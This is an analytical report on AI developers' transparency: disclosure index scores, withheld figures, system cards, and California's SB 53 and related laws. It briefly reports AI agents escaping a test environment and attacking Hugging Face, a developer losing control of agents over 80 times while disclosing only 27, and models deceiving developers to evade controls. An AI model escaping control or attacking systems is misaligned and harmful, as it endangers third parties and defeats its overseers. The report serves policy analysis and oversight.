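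Mistral's 37-point drop may partly reflect changes in how the index assessed the company and which product it covered. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile one from what they could find. Reports they compiled scored about half as much as those that companies wrote. Mistral's flagship had also changed from a model that anyone could download to one that it kept on its own servers. But Anthropic also stopped writing its own report and lost only 5 points, so the change of method does not necessarily cause a large drop.

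### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Facts that a company published one year and withheld the next are better evidence of erosion, because a stricter scoring rule cannot explain a missing number. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it gave neither figure for its new model, and instead pointed to the carbon-offset programmes of the companies that supply its computing. Wan and colleagues found several other such cases.

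| Company | Information | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | Not given |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Not given |
| Meta | Chips used in training | Type and number | Type and total hours of use |
| OpenAI | Enforcement of usage rules | How it finds misuse and warns, suspends or bans users | A brief remark that the model can refuse some image requests |

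The researchers chose these as examples, so they don't show how common such losses are. The losses also differ in importance. Meta stopped giving the number of chips but did publish their total hours of use, which are at least as useful for estimating how much computing power it used. OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft was already well known. AI21 Labs' figures are a more serious loss because outsiders have no other way to learn them.

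AI21 Labs may also have felt freer to discuss an old model. Its 2024 report covered Jurassic-2, which was then more than a year old, while Jamba 1.6 had been on sale for only a few months when the company prepared its 2025 report. Rivals gain less from details of a model that newer ones have overtaken. If so, AI21 Labs might publish Jamba's figures later, and the change would be partly a delay.

Companies other than AI21 Labs also began to disclose less. About half of the companies in the 2025 index described the stages of training and the purpose of each, a smaller share than in earlier editions. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were among those that had stopped doing so.

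### Late, thin and missing cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model. On April 2 a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that a model card was "forthcoming", but Google did not publish one until mid-April. OpenAI had released its deep research tool, which searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the system card that described its risks. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but critics complained that it was short and lacked detail.

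Rivalry could cause such delays even if competitors could learn nothing from the cards. A company that delays a launch to finish its safety report loses weeks of sales and attention to whoever launches first. Google told the reporters that it had tested Gemini before release, so by its account only the writing was unfinished. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, blamed the pressure to be first and best. Politics may also have contributed, because the Trump administration had just rescinded an executive order on AI and was promising lighter regulation.

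The 2025 AI Agent Index, by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with several steps, such as booking travel or editing software, often with little supervision. Only four had a system card of their own. For 25 of them, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests.

Tests of a model alone would miss some dangers of an agent built on it. For example, the model may be able to delete a customer's files once a company connects it to an email account and a file system, which it cannot do when it only answers questions. The agent's developer can still reply that the underlying model already has a card. Many agents also come from companies that buy a model from someone else, so each company can treat the documentation as the other's job.

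### How system cards grew

Some developers publish far more than they used to. Workroom Productions (2026) counted 6 pages of tests and assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 in its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The later card covers honesty and deployment risks, and includes a psychologist's analysis of the model.

The research group Free Systems collected 22 model and system cards in 2026, totaling about 476,000 words. Campsie and colleagues report that the system cards in this collection averaged about 30,700 words, roughly a third of a typical novel. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Every OpenAI card in the collection was shorter than the system-card average, and the longest, for GPT-6 Astra, has 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*.

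The group's website has since expanded to 28 models from nine developers, released between April 2025 and September 2026. Nine of the models are from OpenAI and seven are from Anthropic. The collection therefore mostly reflects the two companies that publish the most documentation, and it would omit a developer that published nothing.

The growth is not limited to those two, though. xAI, which tied for last place in the 2025 index, published its first extensive card with Grok 4.6 in August 2026. By then disclosure was not entirely voluntary, because a California law on AI risk disclosure had been in force since January. Critics have accused some developers of breaching it.

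Longer cards are not always easier to use. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz publishes book-length commentaries on individual cards, and Campsie and colleagues see the need for them as a sign that the cards have become hard to read. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers rarely report how their leading models do on standard tests of responsible AI, such as tests of fairness. A company can add dozens of pages about tests it designed without giving any figure that readers can compare with a competitor's.

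Developers have also begun to publish more about what happens after release. In September 2026 Anthropic described cases in which it had stopped people from misusing its models, including one involving a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali, as Allison-Hope and Wallace recount. The non-profit Partnership on AI tracked 13 developers and reviewed more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). It found that between 2025 and 2026 the leading companies made significant progress in sharing data on how people use their models, while the rest made little. Outsiders still cannot tell how often the models cause harm.

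Not all companies have become less willing to answer outsiders' questions, either. Five of nine companies completed a 2026 survey for a safety index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. The institute's chair told Axios that companies had shown little interest at first (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). In the same index, the institute criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. A company can therefore weaken its safety commitments even as it describes its policy more fully.

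### Whether proprietary cost predicts what companies withhold

If developers mainly fear helping competitors, they should disclose little about how they make a model and more about the finished product. The 2025 index allows a rough test of this. The table shows the average share of points that the 13 companies earned on various subjects, and the last column is a judgement about how a rival could use the information.

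| Subject | Average score | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% | High |
| How people use the model | 25% | Moderate: shows where demand is |
| Computing power, hardware and energy | 26% | High |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | High |
| Risks and risk tests | 32% | Low |
| Abilities and ability tests | 40% | Low |
| Rules for users | 69% | Low |
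| Safeguards in products built on the model | 75% | Low |

The prediction mostly holds. Companies said least about data and computing power, and most about rules and safeguards that a competitor can see anyway by using the product.

Risk is the main exception. A rival would learn little about building a better model from the results of a safety test, yet only 4 of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, while 12 published results on ability. Wan and colleagues suggest that admitting risks could invite lawsuits. Developers also have a reason to advertise what a model does well, so they seem to be choosing which results to publish more than protecting secrets. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) also found the largest gaps in tests for deception, false statements and child safety, although a category worth more points can also lose more. The long system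 cards of 2026 therefore followed a period in which developers published little about risk.

Once a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download, competitors can inspect the model's size and structure, so the company protects nothing by leaving them out of its documents. All five developers of downloadable models in the index earned at least 75% of the points for basic information about the model. Of the eight that kept their models closed, six earned none. Yet four of the five open developers disclosed almost as little as the closed ones about the size and make-up of their training data, which nobody can determine from the weights. Proprietary cost would explain this difference between subjects, whereas a general preference for openness would not.

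Companies could also be withholding details of their training data for fear of copyright claims, but that fear would hardly explain why they withhold figures on computing power. Google said in its response to the index that exact computing figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic wrote that it kept information private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property".

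Google also argued that hostile users could combine such figures to reverse-engineer its models. This is plausible for some technical details, but security is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they guard their models against theft to earn the point for it, even though openness on that subject seems most likely to help an attacker. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, a figure that would be of little use to a thief but could help a competitor plan its budget.

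### Competition or company priorities

Wan and colleagues attribute the scores mainly to company priorities. They point out that even on subjects where most companies disclose almost nothing, at least one discloses nearly everything. Openness is therefore possible in this industry.

Companies do not all face the same competitive pressure. IBM estimates that its flagship model cost $10 million to develop, and Writer estimates $7 million to $8 million for its own. The leading developers spend far more and could probably learn little from how such cheap models were built. Wan and colleagues observe that companies were most secretive about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it.

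Disclosure also depends on a company's customers. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the legal risk and may want to know where the training data came from. IBM competes for such buyers by advertising its openness.

Amazon helps separate the influence of customers from that of competition, because it sells its models mainly to businesses but also competes with the leading developers. It scored 39, between OpenAI and Google, and earned only 11% of the points for computing power. If customers determined disclosure, its score should have been close to IBM's. One company is weak evidence, but the result suggests that business customers are not enough to make a developer disclose when it is also competing for the lead.

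The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a counterexample. Its R1 model competed with the best American ones in early 2025, yet the company disclosed how long training took and which chips it used, and ranked third for disclosure about computing power. DeepSeek had good reason to disclose this, since it had become famous for training strong models cheaply. A challenger may gain more from proving its efficiency than it loses by revealing its methods, just as some firms in the economic models benefit when rivals learn that their costs are low.

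How much a company cares about transparency depends partly on what it would lose, so priorities and competition are not really separate explanations. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to follow a company whose competitive position changed while its managers and customers stayed the same. Meta may come closest, having ranked first in 2023 and last among the same six companies in 2025, as its models became more central to its business. But its AI division was also reorganized, so even that case is unclear.

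### Evidence withheld so as not to help other developers

Outside reviewers sometimes see what a company withholds from the public. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models would sabotage work, and showed METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, both the full and redacted drafts. Anthropic's next risk report, in February 2026, relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it summarized but did not publish, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

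In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Readers cannot check most of the basis for this estimate because Anthropic redacted the bulk of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

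This is the clearest recent case of a developer withholding safety evidence because of what others would do with it. The motive is ambiguous, because a company would hide methods that could help its rivals whether it wanted to stay ahead or sincerely believed that faster progress anywhere is dangerous. OpenAI cited both concerns to explain the gaps in its GPT-4 report. In both cases readers couldn't see what was withheld, but here METR's staff had seen the evidence and could vouch for the conclusion.

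OpenAI made the opposite choice that month. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but argued that the industry's need for shared safety measures mattered more. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

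Raschka, a researcher who writes about language models, called OpenAI's release of the figures "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thanked the company for publishing them even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage. The release is good evidence that competitive pressure does not always prevent disclosure, because no law required it and the figures had obvious value to competitors.

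The figures OpenAI published were also flattering, and a company whose progress had stalled would have had much less reason to publish them. They show that OpenAI's models improved quickly but not how OpenAI improved them, which is the combination the economic models predict. Competitors cannot place their own models on the same scale, because OpenAI measured the loss on a private sample of its own computer code.

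Pachocki wants all developers to report a common measure. Until they do, OpenAI's competitors can study its figures without publishing their own, as in the earlier example of five firms that each gain by letting the others disclose. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that companies start with a simpler measure, the computing power they used to train each model. They already know this figure and could publish it immediately. OpenAI included the figure for GPT-3 in its 2020 paper on the model.

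## Legal duties on AI system cards and their first tests

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish some of the safety information in their system cards. The law deals mainly with catastrophic risks. It does not require developers to reveal how much computing power they used or what data they trained on, though a separate California law covers training data. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

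### What SB 53 requires

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The total includes any later training that refines the model. A large frontier developer also had revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give:

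- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it

Most product announcements already contain much of this information. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework.

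A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A report that left out unfair treatment, false answers and most harms to children could therefore comply.

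The report is due at or before release. Publishing a card as late as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law for any model above the computing threshold. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information, so a developer that already publishes cards on time may have little to add.

Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. Developers send two other documents only to the state.

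| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | Public |
| Transparency report | At or before release | Public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | State emergency office |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | State emergency office |

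If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### Redactions and penalties

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This improves on voluntary system cards, whose readers may never learn that something is missing. But developers do not have to send the state the full version or justify the redaction in advance, as companies must when they claim secrecy in toxic-release reports. And because the law requires summaries, a developer can often leave a detail out instead of redacting it.

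SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The economic models of unraveling assume a ban of this kind.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it. Even for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum for one violation is less than a day's sales. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, though they must also publish transparency reports.

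Relying on one enforcer is risky, as shown by the US law on clinical-trial results, which has seldom been enforced. However, SB 53 protects employees who manage safety risks if they report violations, which gives the Attorney General a source of information that outsiders lack.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

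The states differ most on outside checks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Illinois requires developers to use outside evaluators. California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used them. California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's legislators dropped theirs after fierce opposition. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours.

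CSIS also found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill. The laws that passed are therefore better suited to keeping developers from dropping or delaying their reports than to making them disclose much more.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and it gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, about which they have volunteered very little, and keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request.

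The European rules impose stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models it considers dangerous enough. The rules also cover a wider range of harms than California's law, such as violations of people's rights and damage to the environment.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its standard documentation form has fields for a model's size, training computation and energy use. The form is much closer to the fixed format of the toxic-release inventory than anything in SB 53. But developers fill it in for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models, and they do not have to publish it.

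### Whether federal law overrides the states

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). It considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it.

That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws with a light national framework. In June, the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) described press reports of a possible deal in which technology companies would support online safety bills in return for some federal override.

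SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a large buyer could reduce public disclosure as well as increase it.

Morrison Foerster notes that all three states let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. In California, this option covers only incident reports. Replacing a state duty with an equally strong federal one would not reduce disclosure and would save developers from filing similar reports in several states. A weaker national law that overrode the state laws would release every developer from the stronger state duties at once.

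### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had published the required framework in May. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company undertook to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers:

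- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four dangers.

OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyberattack ability. It described the newer document as explaining how the company's existing practices fit legal requirements.

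That defence is plausible for cyberattacks, where OpenAI published a serious finding under another name. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess. A model's escape from control is one of the three kinds of event in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but large developers must also publish summaries of the assessments under their frameworks.

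No court has decided how to count violations. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court treated each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing rating separately.

Whoever is right, the dispute shows one advantage of a legal duty. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's cards with a published promise and identify exactly what was missing. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have rewritten or ignored that promise at little legal risk.

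### The Attorney General's suit

A larger case reached court without relying openly on SB 53. In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

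Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack did not trigger the law's disclosure rules. A transparency report is due only when a developer releases a model, and these models were still in testing. Most of the incidents that developers must report to the state involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk.

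OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training or testing. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had already suffered the bad publicity, so it had reason to want the same duty for competitors. Its request fits the earlier five-firm example, in which firms would rather have a rule that binds them all than disclose alone.

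The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September and sued on November 16. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of failing to follow its own policies. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 as supporting evidence, because the unfair-competition law prohibits any unlawful business practice.

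The penalties Bonta requests also come from the older law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they are $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. It would take 400 such violations to match SB 53's maximum for one. Bonta also wants the court to stop the alleged practices and make the defendants give up any profits from them, which could matter much more to OpenAI than the fines.

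According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, about a third. The others may have been minor, but outsiders cannot check this.

Even the state had trouble getting details, Bonta alleges. He says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The case has not gone to trial.

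The same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private groups cannot recover SB 53's penalties, so they too sued under the older Unfair Competition Law.

### Companies write the rules they must follow

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise. As Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

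Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for four dangers and publish a rating for each, while another promises only to consider whatever tests seem appropriate. Both then release a model without testing whether it can escape control. The first developer risks a fine, but the second probably does not. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to remove exact commitments from its framework.

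OpenAI could end its dispute with the Midas Project in future releases by publishing the tiers, or by deleting them from its framework and explaining why. A deletion would at least be public, because SB 53 requires the company to publish its reasons within 30 days. Under a voluntary policy, readers might have to compare old and new versions to notice the change.

AEI defends this flexibility by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it does not justify letting a company decide whether to report results for a danger named in the statute.

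### Models that fall below the computing threshold

The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations excludes some of the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer calculations than this.

Anthropic remains a frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but it must publish transparency reports only for models above the threshold. It could therefore stop publishing system cards for its other models without violating this part of SB 53.

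More efficient training will widen the gap. If a developer needs 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train a model this year, and a better method cuts that by two-thirds next year, the developer can then train an equally capable model with about 0.7 × 10²⁶. The new model is just as dangerous, but the developer no longer has to report on it. A factory can also fall below the threshold for toxic-release reporting while still using a chemical, but it has to use less of the chemical, while the AI model keeps all its ability.

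Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the law covers, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. The definition also doesn't mention computing power a developer uses to produce training data with another model, so companies could count it differently.

Critics of SB 1047 had predicted this problem, warning that a fixed threshold could cover routine models while missing smaller ones with dangerous abilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass.

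A separate paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of covering each model according to the computing power used to train it. Anthropic could not then avoid a report by training more efficiently. This approach could burden large companies with reports on harmless models and miss a small company with a dangerous one. Exempting models that score poorly on tests of dangerous abilities would reduce the burden, but it would also give developers a reason to choose easy tests or make little effort to bring out a model's full abilities.

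### Different formats and private reports

The legislature said it wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 standardizes little of what matters for safety. Every report has to state a model's release date and languages, while a developer can summarize whichever catastrophic-risk tests it chose, in its own words and units. One company might report the share of hacking tasks a model completed, and another might say only that its model stayed below an internal danger level. Both reports could comply with the law without letting readers tell which model was more dangerous.

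Incident reports have a more consistent format. Developers must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use. But these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the summaries of risks from internal use. From January 2027 the emergency office will publish information about incidents each year, but only in combined, anonymous form, so readers will not learn which company had the most.

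*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies another weakness, which is that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't set out what investigation should follow or what evidence companies must keep. Regulators could therefore receive only a short report.

Private reporting lets a developer tell the state about a security flaw without telling attackers, and about a new method without telling competitors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, called its approach "trust but verify". For that to work, a regulator needs information that companies would not give the public.

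The danger is that private reports will replace public ones. A developer under pressure to explain an incident could reply that it has already told the state. CSIS reports that five leading developers have also agreed to let a federal testing centre evaluate models before release, and none of the state laws would make the results public. There is no clear evidence yet that such arrangements reduce public disclosure. If they did, the difference between OpenAI's two counts of incidents shows how much information the public could lose.

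### Proposals for fixed fields and deadlines

One remedy is a common form for the safety results in every system card. The usual objection is that any form will soon become outdated. A test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be too easy next year, and a developer could train a model specifically to do well on it.

The form could fix the questions and let developers choose the tests. For each danger, the developer would state which tests it ran, when and on which version of the model, what the results were, and who checked them. The developer could replace an old test, but if it skipped a danger, the blank would be obvious. A form with a space for OpenAI's rating of each of the four dangers would have shown the gaps on the day each model came out.

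This would reveal omissions but not make results comparable, because companies could still choose different tests. A small set of common tests, revised every year, would help, but developers would have a strong interest in influencing which tests were chosen.

SB 53's main deadline comes too late for dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's proposed amendment would extend monitoring to training and testing. The best objection to immediate publication is that a detailed account of how a model escaped could help attackers exploit the same flaw. A developer could report confidentially at first and publish an account once the affected organizations had fixed the problem. SB 53 does not require the later account, so details that were sensitive for only a few weeks can stay secret indefinitely.

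Delaying disclosure could also reduce the harm from revealing trade secrets. A developer might publish its computing figures a year after a model's release, when competitors would learn less from them. But that would do little for customers deciding whether to use the model before then.

### Proposals for outside checks and conditions set by buyers

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies two choices that will shape the law: which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Scott Singer was the lead writer, working with Ziosi and eleven others. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another the state emergency office,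 so the group knows the field well, but some of its members have ties to it.

Developers' main objection to outside checks is the risk to trade secrets. xAI made a similar argument when it sued over California's separate law on training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes the suit. The argument is much stronger against publication than against confidential review. Anthropic, for example, showed METR evidence that it withheld from the public, and METR could then publish its own judgement. An evaluator still needs strict security and independence from the developer that pays it.

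If evaluators check only that a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass. Certification in the chemical industry had a similar weakness. Evaluators would learn more by repeating some of the developer's safety tests and comparing the results with its system card. Once Illinois's requirement applies, researchers could see whether companies' published results become more accurate or outside evaluation becomes another formality.

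Large buyers could act before legislators do. A bank, hospital group or government department could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had published a complete card, much as the leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. This condition could apply to models below the computing threshold and to companies that no state law covers. Buyers would have to insist on publication, because a card shared privately would inform only them.

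Developers might respond by publishing the minimum that satisfies their customers. Buyers also care more about reliability, copyright and the security of their own data than about catastrophes that would mostly harm other people. A buyer that needs the best model may have few suppliers and may not want to reject one over a missing test. Buyers would have more influence if several of them adopted the same form, since a developer could then lose many contracts by leaving one field blank.

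The same objection applies to legal duties. A company that once published a long system card could cut it down to the few summaries that SB 53 requires. Companies had not generally done this in the law's first year. Anthropic's cards had grown much longer, and xAI had published its first extensive one. Both companies could still publish less in their next cards, because SB 53 encourages developers to exceed its requirements but does not oblige them to.
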